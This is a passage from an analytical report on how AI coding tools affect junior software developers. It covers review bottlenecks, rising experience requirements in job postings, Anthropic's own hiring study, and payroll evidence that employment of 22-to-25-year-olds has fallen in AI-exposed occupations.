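Evidence on finished software suggests that many teams are closer to the second case than the last. Demirer and colleagues found that the tools that raised commits by 180% raised releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. They attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it. In their model, each stage combines human effort with the output of the stage before, and the elasticity of substitution measures how far more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra review. They estimate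 0.25, so extra code makes up for very little of a shortage of reviewers. Their data are observational and mostly from public projects, but the finding fits what developers at Microsoft and Anthropic said about review.

Developers report a similar gap between speed and results. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR suspects that people spend some of the saved time on tasks that are now quick but don't matter much, such as building an unnecessary dashboard. METR's own staff, who know how poorly people estimate such gains, reported the smallest gains in value.

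### Written knowledge and experience

One common explanation for why the seniors' part of the work would be harder to speed up is that seniors and juniors bring different kinds of knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call knowledge codified when people can write it down and teach it, as in textbooks and formal procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentoring and seeing many real cases. For example, how a database treats an apostrophe is codified knowledge, but often only someone who has worked in the shop for years knows which of its old programs will break if somebody changes the address table.

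The distinction would explain both why beginners gain from AI and why firms might want fewer of them. A code-completion tool gives beginners textbook knowledge that their senior colleagues already have, so the beginners speed up more. But textbook knowledge was much of what a graduate could offer an employer, and the employer can now get it by subscribing to the tool.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea across occupations. They scored codified knowledge mainly by the formal education a job requires, and tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Employment grew more slowly for entry-level workers in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. The first pattern is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of college graduates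 in each occupation, but the second still holds. They caution that neither result establishes causation, and comparing whole occupations cannot separate junior from senior developers.

Some executives describe their hiring in the same terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. The headline goes further than Clark's remark, which did not say that Anthropic had stopped hiring beginners. Anthropic is a research laboratory, so its hiring is a poor guide to hiring at an insurer or a retailer.

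The line between the two kinds of knowledge may also move. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) points out that earlier software could only follow explicit rules, whereas modern AI learns from examples, as people do when they learn to ride a bicycle. An AI system that has seen millions of bug fixes may have picked up some of a senior developer's sense of where a bug is, but it has had less chance to learn about a particular company's old programs.

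### Pay when part of the job disappears

Autor and Thompson set out their own theory in full in *Expertise* (2025). It concerns expertise, meaning the ability to do tasks that most workers cannot do without training. Most jobs combine expert and inexpert tasks, and Autor and Thompson assume that one worker has to do all the tasks that remain after automation. If machines take over the inexpert tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify for it, employment falls and pay rises. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

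Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them the problem-solving. Accounting clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by 39%, and their number fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder calculations, and the work that remained was counting and stocking. Their pay fell by 13%, and their number rose by 175%. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They assume that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, and acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might instead have fallen because customers needed no more accounts.

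The theory's prediction for programming depends on whether junior development is a separate occupation. Autor and Thompson note that basic coding may be an inexpert task for a senior engineer but an expert one for a junior. If software development is a single occupation, AI has taken over its easier tasks, and developer jobs should become fewer, better paid and harder for beginners to get, as accounting clerks' jobs did. If junior development is a separate occupation, AI has taken over its most skilled part, and junior jobs should become more numerous, worse paid and easier to get.

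The first reading fits better at present, because the remaining work of specifying and checking code takes more judgement than typing it. But base pay has so far changed little with AI exposure, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that either the two effects are cancelling out or pay is slow to adjust.

### Why junior hiring could recover

The best reason to expect a recovery is the history of demand. Bessen calculates that new tools and methods raised output per developer by 150% between 2003 and 2025, and the number of developers grew anyway. He finds it hard to see why a further 50% increase in output would reduce it. For the near future, he expects firms to need people to design new products and check that the software does what the design requires. This is a good argument about developers in general, but it applies to juniors only if the seniors who direct and review their work can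 handle the extra features.

That limit could loosen if automatic review of the kind Anthropic uses becomes reliable elsewhere, because a senior could then oversee more features and more people. The team above would move towards the last row of its table. But reliable automatic review would also make it easier for teams to do without juniors.

Juniors may also become cheaper to supervise because they can take coding questions to AI, as Bastos and Ribeiro's interviewees did. If that cuts the time spent explaining the bug above and checking the fix from 15 minutes to five, the junior's fix costs $50 and the senior's still costs $60, so the bug goes to the junior again. That such a small change is enough suggests the balance between juniors and seniors could shift back as easily as it shifted away. But a junior's fix could just as easily need more checking, if AI lets beginners submit code they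 do not understand.

Technology also creates new kinds of work. US statistical agencies did not list web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. In the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, Autor and three co-authors argue that new work creates demand for scarce expertise and offsets some of the jobs lost to automation. Autor and Thompson add that the new jobs usually go to people other than those who lost the old ones, and may not come quickly enough to make up for the losses.

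Beginners could benefit from how new coding agents are. Respondents to METR's survey had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months, so a graduate who starts today is not far behind them in using agents. However, the graduate has about 12 years less experience in judging what to ask an agent for and whether the result is right.

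## Whether employers ask more of beginners

Employers can ask more of beginners by requiring more years of experience, requiring different skills, or expecting more or better work from the people they hire. Researchers have counted the years of experience requested in millions of job postings, but their measures of skills are cruder. The evidence on expected output is even weaker, and the most detailed account comes from one AI company writing about its own staff.

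### Years, skills and output

Suppose the online shop used to advertise for a developer with one year's experience, and had the new hire add fields to forms for the first few months. It could start asking for three years' experience to do the same work, keep asking for one year but also ask for someone who can settle requirements with the warehouse staff, or leave the posting alone and expect the new hire to build the whole delivery-address feature. The postings would show the extra years and the new skill, but not the larger workload.

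Output is also the hardest standard to judge, because a junior can now deliver senior-sized work without a senior's understanding of it. Suppose a first-year junior at an online shop asks a coding agent to build a feature that lets customers split one order between two addresses. The shop would once have given this work to a senior, because it affects payment, stock and delivery. She submits a pull request the next day, and all the tests pass. The reviewer asks what happens to a discount when the customer returns one of the two parcels. She doesn't know, and she can't explain why the agent stored the address with the parcel instead of the order.

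She has met a senior standard for size and speed, but her change may still cost the firm more than a senior's would. Suppose, as before, that a senior earns $100 an hour and a junior $50. A senior with the same agent builds the feature in eight hours and another senior reviews it in one, which costs $900. If the junior also takes eight hours and can explain her choices, the review takes two hours and the total is $600. If she can't explain them, the reviewer has to work out the design alone, which takes six hours and brings the total to $1,000. The firm therefore saves $400 when she can explain the change.

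Problems may also appear later, as they did for the Brazilian junior whose client found the error in a business rule he had not mastered. Experienced people worry about this too. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people. Many could now succeed at tasks outside their normal expertise, but some feared losing technical depth or becoming less able to supervise the AI. If a firm expects juniors to build bigger features but not to understand the code, it mostly moves work onto its reviewers.

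### Junior postings after ChatGPT

Westby and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the years of experience employers ask for, using job postings that the company Lightcast collects from more than 50,000 online sources. They counted junior and senior postings for each job title, city region and month, and compared how the counts changed. Their main estimates cover the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

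Junior postings fell by 14 to 15% relative to senior ones. Given the standard error, the true figure plausibly lies between about 9% and 19%. The gap between the two had shown no clear trend before the release.

To see whether juniors were also losing ground outside programming, Westby and colleagues repeated the analysis for mechanical engineers, who have similar education and salaries but do more hands-on work that AI cannot take over. They found no clear break around November 2022, but the monthly estimates are noisy enough that they could hide a modest fall.

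They also compared developers with people in other computer and mathematical occupations. The gap between junior and senior postings widened by 11 to 13% more for developers. But the same regression implies that junior postings in the other computer jobs also fell by about 14% relative to senior ones. Adding the two effects gives a relative fall of about 25% for junior developers, well above the 14 to 15% in the main estimate. Every version shows a relative fall for junior developers, but its exact size is less certain.

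Junior postings fell by about 20% relative to senior ones at the fifth of firms that posted the most jobs before ChatGPT, and by 13% at the rest. Westby and colleagues suggest that large firms found it easier to experiment with AI and reorganise their teams. The larger fall at big recruiters seems to conflict with Yu and Moon's guess that training programmes at large firms protect juniors' work, although Yu and Moon were writing about South Korea and about people who already had jobs.

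### From 5.30 to 5.64 years

The average experience requirement in developer postings rose by about four months, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later. Westby and colleagues used a shift-share decomposition to measure how much of the rise came from employers asking for more experience in the same jobs and how much came from a more senior mix of advertised jobs.

The overall average is the years of experience employers ask for in each job title, weighted by that title's share of postings.

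| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software Engineer: share of postings | 80% | 75% |
| Software Engineer: average years asked for | 4 | 4.4 |
| Lead Engineer: share of postings | 20% | 25% |
| Lead Engineer: average years asked for | 9 | 9 |
| Average over all postings | 5.00 | 5.55 |

With the old shares and the new required years, the average is 0.80 × 4.4 + 0.20 × 9 = 5.32, so higher requirements alone raise it by 0.32 years. With the new shares and the old required years, it is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 5.25, so the changed mix alone raises it by 0.25. The two effects add up to 0.57, slightly more than the true rise of 0.55, because the title that became more demanding also became less common.

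In the real data, required experience rose by about 0.35 years within job titles, and the change in the mix of titles added about 0.01 years. Westby and colleagues conclude that employers kept the same titles and raised the requirements for them, especially for titles such as Software Engineer, which firms use for people at many levels.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the arithmetic shows. Suppose that 40 of the 80 Software Engineer postings required two years of experience and 40 required six, for an average of four. If firms then withdrew eight of the two-year postings and added eight six-year ones, the average would rise to 4.4, and the decomposition would count the whole increase as "within title". Yet firms would only have advertised fewer beginner jobs and more experienced ones under the same title, without raising the requirement for any particular job. The rise in average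 years may therefore partly reflect the fall in junior postings rather than a separate change.

A smaller sample, limited to combinations of employer, title and city that appear both before and after ChatGPT's release, partly addresses this problem. There, the share of postings asking for three years of experience or less fell from 21.7% in October 2022 to 14.7% a year later, so the shift did not come only from employers that asked for less experience leaving the market. It is still unclear from this sample whether employers rewrote beginners' jobs or stopped advertising them.

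Many postings don't state how many years of experience they require. In the main sample, the share asking for three years or fewer fell by 5.6 percentage points in the year to October 2023. The share asking for four or more rose by only 1.3 points, less than the 1.8-point rise the year before. Most of the fall was offset by a rise in the share listing no experience requirement, from 30.2% to 34.6%. Some employers may therefore have stopped stating a requirement without raising it.

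Westby and colleagues tried to settle this by training a model on the postings that do give a figure. The model uses the title, skills, pay, employer and other details to predict whether an unlabelled posting is for a junior or a senior, and it is right 74% of the time. By its predictions, the ratio of senior to junior jobs also rose sharply among unlabelled postings after ChatGPT's release. This supports their reading, although the model's error rate leaves some doubt.

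The average of more than five years also covers the whole occupation, most of which is not entry-level. An employer that asks for three years of experience may still hire someone with one. Raymond and Dillon studied the people hired rather than the postings, and found that the juniors who joined firms using Copilot were no better qualified than before.

### The share of beginner postings by 2026

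The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a nonprofit that promotes computing among young women, published newer figures in December 2026, drawn from tens of millions of postings. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of developer postings asking for two years' experience or less fell from 19.3% in early 2022 to 14.1% in early 2026. The share asking for ten years or more rose from 10.7% to 15.9% over the same period, and has been the larger of the two since early 2023.

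The share of developer jobs advertised for beginners can fall even when the number of those jobs rises. If employers in a city advertise 1,000 developer jobs and 193 are for beginners, the share is 19.3%. If they later advertise 1,400 and 197 are for beginners, the share is 14.1%, but beginners have four more jobs to apply for. The actual number of beginner postings also fell, by nearly 30% since ChatGPT's launch. The headline figure of 27% in the coverage matches the relative fall in the share (5.2 points out of 19.3), not the fall in the number of postings.

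The two changes in share are also the same size, 5.2 points, so the share in between stayed at 70%. Rather than turning beginner jobs into jobs for ten-year veterans, employers probably raised requirements a little across the whole range, so that some two-year jobs became three-year jobs, some nine-year jobs became ten-year jobs, and the middle lost about as many postings at the top as it gained at the bottom. The figures would be the same if employers had posted fewer beginner jobs and more jobs for veterans without changing the requirements of any individual job.

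Median advertised pay for senior developers rose 26%, from $137,000 to $173,000. For entry-level developers it rose 20%, from about $95,000 to $114,000, with a slight decline since late 2025. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the report, told Lichtenberg that "the bar is going up" and that more people will need a rigorous computer science education. Girls Who Code has an interest in that conclusion, but this has no obvious bearing on the counts. About one posting in seven still asked for two years of experience or less, so Lichtenberg's summary that employers have stopped hiring people to learn on the job is too strong.

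### Which skills employers want

Westby and colleagues also looked for changes in the skills that employers want from juniors. For each of the 100 skills named most often in developer postings, they calculated what share of the postings that included it were for junior jobs. They fitted a straight line to that share from October 2021 to October 2022, extended the line to November 2023, and compared this prediction with the actual share.

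| Skill named in the posting | Junior share, November 2023 | Share predicted from the earlier trend | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal communication | 20.9% | 0% | +20.9 |
| Problem solving | 16.7% | 13.1% | +3.6 |
| Programming languages | 19.0% | 16.8% | +2.2 |
| Attention to detail | 25.2% | 23.2% | +2.0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 14.3% | 27.8% | −13.5 |
| Machine learning | 16.8% | 33.5% | −16.7 |

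From this they conclude that the remaining junior jobs moved towards skills that complement AI, such as problem solving, communication and attention to detail, rather than towards AI itself. The table supports this only weakly. The huge figure for communication depends entirely on a prediction of zero. The share of junior jobs asking for communication had been falling before ChatGPT, and extending that fall in a straight line gave zero by November 2023. If the share had simply levelled off, the comparison would still have shown a large "increase".

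The predictions for artificial intelligence and machine learning have the opposite problem, because they assume that a rapid rise over 13 months would have continued for another year. The actual junior share of artificial intelligence postings, 14.3%, was almost the same as the junior share of all developer postings in the main sample a month earlier, 14.5%. On that comparison, employers who wanted AI skills were about as open to juniors as other employers.

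Westby and colleagues describe their figure for communication as the share of junior postings that asked for it, but their formula gives the share of postings asking for it that were junior. If 1,000 postings name problem solving and 167 of them are junior, the junior share is 16.7%. If employers then delete the phrase from 200 senior postings, the share rises to 20.9%, although no junior posting has changed. The remaining evidence is a gain of two to four points in four skills, one of which is programming languages, so it hardly shows a move away from coding.

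They also report that the number of junior postings asking for at least one AI or machine-learning skill fell by 86.1% between October 2022 and October 2024, from 1,915 to 1,029. The correct figure is 46%, since 86.1% comes from dividing the fall by the later count instead of the earlier one. The same error affects the figure for senior postings, which fell from 4,338 to 3,934, or by 9.3% instead of 10.3%. Junior postings still fell far more than senior ones, which supports a weaker version of the finding that AI skills did not protect junior vacancies.

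It applies only to skills in building AI systems, however. Lightcast's list has 110 entries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow (software for building AI models), speech recognition and "interactive kiosk", but it doesn't include coding assistants or coding agents. The figures therefore don't show whether employers now want juniors who can work well with an agent.

In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to list the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings and judge which ones AI could speed up substantially. The postings covered every occupation and ran from January 2021 to June 2025. The average share of such tasks peaked in early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

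They divided the fall much as the decomposition above divides years of experience. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of it came from employers advertising fewer jobs with many AI-suited tasks, 39.5% from changes in the tasks within the same kind of job, and the rest from the two together. The shop would contribute to the first part by advertising for a warehouse supervisor instead of a developer, and to the second by replacing "write tests" with "agree requirements with stores" in the developer's posting. For senior jobs, the change in which jobs employers advertised made up about 71% of the fall, while junior jobs changed in both ways.

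This is better evidence than the skill table is that employers have rewritten junior jobs, because it starts from the tasks. But Wang and colleagues pooled all occupations, so the results may not hold for software. A job with fewer AI-suited tasks is also not necessarily harder, since it may only involve more meetings. And the fall began months before ChatGPT came out, so something besides AI must have started it.

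### What Anthropic wants from its own recruits

Postings can't show what managers expect of the people they hire, but a company can look at its own records, as Anthropic has done. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the junior share of the company's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between March 2025 and June 2026, and that juniors' share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

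These figures are again shares. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, notes that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that the number of its technical hires kept growing. The number of juniors it hired therefore also depends on how fast its technical hiring grew.

The change does seem deliberate. Teams that used Claude heavily began to discuss needing fewer juniors in January 2026, and by April the engineering and research teams had given lower-level technical jobs less priority. In a survey that month, most managers reported hiring for different skills because of AI. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers were hiring fewer people because of it. For the other software managers, who did not report cutting back, the change was in the kind of person they wanted.

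The study's evidence on that comes partly from scorecards, the forms on which interviewers record their judgments of candidates. Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that an automatic classifier counted which abilities interviewers mentioned in the scorecards of the thousands of people hired since 2024. Hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgment over technical knowledge and implementation skills.

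Wilmers and colleagues connect this to a shortage of human attention. By August 2026, the agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In those sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Managing agents, which includes writing instructions for them and building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' work. Somebody who needs detailed instructions is less useful in such a company than somebody who can decide what the agents should do next.

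The scorecards are limited evidence that Anthropic now expects more of beginners. They cover only people who got the job, so they can't show which candidates Anthropic now rejects and why. Interviewers can also mention a candidate's judgment without requiring it. Part of the change in the scorecards may come from Anthropic hiring fewer juniors, because interviewers have more to write about the judgment of someone with ten years' experience than about a graduate's.

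According to the study, the company's average engineer submitted 5.1 times as many batches of code changes as in December 2025. Managers used to that pace may well expect more of newcomers too, but the figure doesn't show that they do.

Wilmers and colleagues also compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the system. Developers deleted or reversed the two at similar rates. This is reassuring about quality at a company with mostly experienced staff, who can catch mistakes before the code goes in, but less so about the junior who couldn't explain her feature. The study drew on employment records, usage logs, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages, scorecards and 17 interviews, but not on performance reviews, which would show how managers judge juniors after hiring them.

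Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which the Yale social scientist Julián Posada described Anthropic's study as the work of a company that wants to sell shares. Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market within weeks. Posada also pointed out that no outside auditor had assessed the findings. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to give development work to AI while hiring fewer beginners, a criticism of the policy rather than the figures.

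Anthropic gains if investors and customers believe that Claude can replace junior staff, and it published no raw data that others could check. The company is unlikely to have miscounted its own junior hires, though, so the doubt applies much more to the explanation. The junior share of its non-technical hires stayed near 26%, which supports a cause specific to technical work. But non-technical staff had also taken up agents, to the point where reading everything their agents wrote would fill half their working week. Heavy AI use alone does not seem to be enough to make managers stop wanting juniors.

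### Coding tests and interviews

Job interviews also show what employers value, and AI has made the usual coding test less informative. Anthropic's performance engineers, who make programs run faster, began giving applicants a take-home test in early 2024, and more than 1,000 people took it. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), Tristan Hume, who designed the test, explains that each new Claude model forced him to redesign it. Claude Opus 4 did better than most human applicants under the same time limit.

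Employers differ on whether applicants may use AI. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic let applicants use AI to polish their CVs and cover letters from July 2025 but still barred it from interviews and most assessments. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes five rounds of interviews at Anthropic, all without AI. One round assesses the candidate's values, and a low score there can rule out someone who has passed every technical round. Google began in 2026 to let candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews, to see how well they work with AI. Its reasoning is that an interview should resemble the job, and by then AI generated 75% of Google's new code, which engineers reviewed.

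TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on the Claude Code desktop app, stopped giving coding interviews in October. Cawley's *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (2026) adds that he told junior engineers "hunger beats tenure". Rieseberg is only one manager, and his remark is at odds with Anthropic's hiring figures.

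It is hard to tell whether these changes help beginners. A graduate with no work history can pass a coding test by practising. If interviewers ask instead about past decisions and mistakes, a candidate with five years' experience has more to say. An interview in which candidates use AI might favour beginners who have used agents throughout their studies, or it might favour people who can spot the agent's errors. Accounts of interviews at a few AI companies can't settle this, partly because these companies attract unusual applicants and have unusual reasons to experiment.

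### More applicants, higher requirements

Employers may also ask for more when they have many applicants to choose from. If 400 people apply for one job, asking for three years' experience instead of one is an easy way to shorten the list, and an employer who gets no applicants drops the requirement. Westby and colleagues acknowledge earlier research, some of it by Modestino herself, which found that employers raised requirements within occupations when the labour market was weak and lowered them when it recovered.

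The software market was weak. In the main sample, developer postings fell from 45,473 in October 2022 to 18,923 a year later. These figures somewhat exaggerate the fall, because the sample leaves out any job title with fewer than five postings in a city region in a given month, and more titles drop below five in a bad year. Still, a fall close to this size leaves many more applicants for each job, and requirements would probably have risen even without ChatGPT.

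The comparison with mechanical engineers only partly addresses this point. It makes a general weakening of the economy a less likely explanation, but a slump confined to the technology industry would not have affected mechanical engineers. The other computer occupations are a fairer comparison because they went through much of the same slump, and junior developers did worse than juniors there. But postings for senior developers also fell by 9 to 11% more than those for seniors in the other computer occupations. Both junior and senior developers were having a harder time, so employers had more of them to choose from.

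Later figures suggest that a temporary surplus of applicants does not fully explain the higher requirements. If it did, requirements should have eased as the market recovered. The number of employed developers has grown since 2023, yet the gap between postings for experienced developers and postings for beginners was still widening in early 2026. Advertised entry-level pay has also risen, which would be unexpected in a surplus. Neither point is decisive. Employment can grow while many graduates still compete for each opening, and entry-level pay may have risen because the remaining entry-level jobs require more.

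Anthropic's hiring is open to the same objection, since few companies have a greater choice of applicants. Huxiu reports that the chief technology officer of Workday, a large software company, left to become an ordinary engineer at Anthropic. A recruiter who announced that she had joined Anthropic received more than 1,000 connection requests. A company with that much choice could fill most technical jobs with experienced people whether or not Claude could do a junior's work. But the share of juniors among Anthropic's non-technical hires held steady, which suggests that the choice of applicants does not fully explain its technical hiring, unless the surplus of experienced applicants was mainly technical.

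AI and a surplus of applicants can also raise requirements together. If AI leads some firms to advertise fewer junior jobs, more graduates apply elsewhere. An insurer that has never bought a coding assistant might then get 400 applications instead of 100 and ask for three years' experience. AI would have raised the insurer's requirements without changing its work, and a study comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss the effect. The cause matters to beginners mainly because it affects how long a requirement lasts. An employer can easily drop a requirement it added to shorten the list of applicants once fewer people apply, but if it added the requirement because an agent now does the simple tasks, it will probably keep it until it finds other work for beginners.

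## How many young developers have jobs

Payroll records count the beginners that firms employ, which can differ from the number they advertise for, because firms fill some jobs without advertising them and leave some advertised jobs empty. The most detailed payroll evidence on young workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. News reports usually quote only its 19% figure, which covers many occupations besides software development. About half of that figure consists of jobs that employers never added.

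### What "down 20%" can mean

Most studies of AI's effect on jobs measure change from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The number of young software developers in ADP's payroll records peaked at about that time, so any fall since then may include some return to normal after the boom. For example, a firm that employed 80 young developers in 2019, 125 at the 2022 peak and 100 today would have 20% fewer than at the peak but 25% more than in 2019.

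A fall in hiring is also different from a fall in employment. Of the firm's 100 young developers, perhaps 25 turn 26 each year and leave the 22-to-25 age band, and another 15 leave the firm. The firm has to hire 40 a year to keep the number at 100. If it hires 30 instead, hiring has fallen by 25%, but after a year the number of young developers has fallen by only 10%, to 90. If it keeps hiring 30 a year, and 40% of the group still age out or leave annually, the number falls to 84, then to 80, and eventually settles at 75. A single cut in hiring can therefore keep reducing employment for years, even if the firm never dismisses anybody.

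Finally, the fall may be measured relative to a comparison group, as with the junior and senior postings in the first section and the 19% fall in the payroll study.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only companies that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Otherwise, a company that changed its payroll provider would look as if it had dismissed everyone. This restriction leaves the sample with no companies founded after January 2021 and very few with under ten employees.

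To decide which jobs AI could affect, they use scores that Eloundou and three co-authors published in *Science* in 2024. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rated the tasks in each occupation, and people checked the ratings. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, so an occupation with four tasks scoring 1, four scoring 0.5 and two scoring 0 gets 0.6. The score measures what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it, and is the same for workers of all ages in an occupation.

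Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide the occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by exposure score. The least exposed quintile includes warehouse labourers, dishwashers and home health aides. The most exposed includes accountants, receptionists, customer service representatives and software developers.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as the other group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). For every 100 workers it had in 2022, the exposed group had 89 in June 2026 instead of 110. Of those 21 missing jobs, 11 existed in 2022 and 10 are jobs that employers would have added if the group had kept pace.

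Total employment at ages 22 to 25 was about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. The two most exposed quintiles had about 57% of the age group's jobs in 2022, so their 11% fall reduced the total by about 6%, and growth in the other quintiles added back about 4%. Employment grew for every older group, by as much as 11% for those aged 35 to 40.

The estimated shortfall is accurate only if the less exposed jobs are a fair benchmark. Some graduates who couldn't find office work may have taken jobs in warehouses or care homes, which would have raised the benchmark. If three of every hundred young workers did so, the less exposed jobs would have grown by only about 3% without them, and the shortfall would be 14%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers had not begun switching between quintiles more often, but that check would miss graduates who never had an exposed job.

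The gap depends almost entirely on age. The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed quintiles, using a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018. Only the figure for the youngest group is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Age | Growth in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points |
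| 26–30 | −4.8 points |
| 31–34 | −1.4 points |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points |

The number of young workers rose in about 30% of the occupations in the quintile most exposed to AI, compared with about 60% in the least exposed quintile. Total employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

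### Why the headline moved from 13% to 19%

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and a later one with data to September 2025 reported 16%. The 19% figure isn't directly comparable with these. The earlier figures were regression estimates that compared exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of anything that hit the whole firm at once, and the 19% makes no such adjustment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the revision, reports that the shortfall on the new measure was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months.

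Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices. The old method also now gives weaker support for their finding. Under the sample rules of the August 2025 version, the estimated within-firm fall for the most exposed quintile was about 11%. Applying the same rules to the current data gives a fall of about 5%, which is not statistically significant. The estimated fall for the second most exposed quintile is still about 12%. The first estimate shrank partly because of improvements to the data, so the change isn't a sign that young workers' prospects recovered.

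One of those improvements also affects the new headline figure. ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers, and the researchers now fill the gap with the worker's previous title or, if there isn't one, the next title. With this method, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile is 12% below its 2022 level. The fall is 8% if they leave the gaps alone and 7% if they use only previous titles. Using later titles might exaggerate a decline, because someone hired in 2022 without a recorded title has had years to acquire one, while someone hired last month has not and drops out of the count. The same problem would affect less exposed jobs, so the comparison between the two groups is more reliable than either group's figure alone. Employment of young workers fell in exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones under all three methods.

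The pattern has continued in more recent months. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, who reports the results each month, writes in *Canaries Dashboard* that young employment in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, the 33rd month in a row with a year-on-year fall. A month later, Richardson reported a 3% fall for July. Young employment in the least exposed jobs was flat year on year in both months, so the gap between the two groups widened because of losses in exposed jobs rather than gains elsewhere. The smaller fall in July is not enough to show that the trend is turning.

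### Developers aged 22 to 25

The 19% applies to office work in general. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed quintiles hardly changes, so software developers do not account for it.

The commonly cited figure for developers is a fall of nearly 20%, which dates from 2025. ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, reported that employment of the youngest software developers in July 2025 was 20% below its late 2022 peak. The August 2026 revision charts developer employment by age but gives no percentage. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the series monthly, reported "large declines" for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest.

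The 20% is an absolute fall, so it is not comparable with the 19%. For illustration, if the number of older developers grew by 10% over the same period, the number of the youngest developers would be 27% lower than if it had grown at the same rate.

The modest declines among slightly older developers are more recent. In July 2025, the number of developers aged 26 to 30 was mostly flat, and the number aged 31 to 34 had grown. One possible reason is that AI has begun to affect people with more experience. But part of the change would have happened anyway, because people whom firms would have hired at 23 in 2023, but didn't, are also missing from the 26-year-old developers of 2026. The shortage of beginners reaches older ages each year unless firms make it up by hiring more people in their late twenties.

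None of these figures gives the number of young developers, but the Current Population Survey, the government's main monthly household survey, allows a rough estimate. It covers about 60,000 of the roughly 130 million households in the United States, so each surveyed household represents more than 2,000. In a typical month the survey includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, which puts the total somewhere around 100,000. That sample is too small to track changes, because with 36 respondents, chance alone would commonly move the count by six, or 17%, from one month to the next.

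### Fewer hired, no more leaving

Employment can shrink because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they were absent the month before, and a separation when a worker is no longer there the next month. They total each over twelve months and divide by the number of workers employed at the start.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, for all ages and at all levels of exposure. Among young workers, the drop in the separation rate was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. If a wave of dismissals had hit the highly exposed jobs, the rate would have fallen less there. The difference between the two groups arose in hiring, so the earlier example of the firm that hires 30 instead of 40 is close to what the records show. As in that example, a steadily widening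 gap doesn't necessarily mean that firms are cutting their hiring of beginners further each year.

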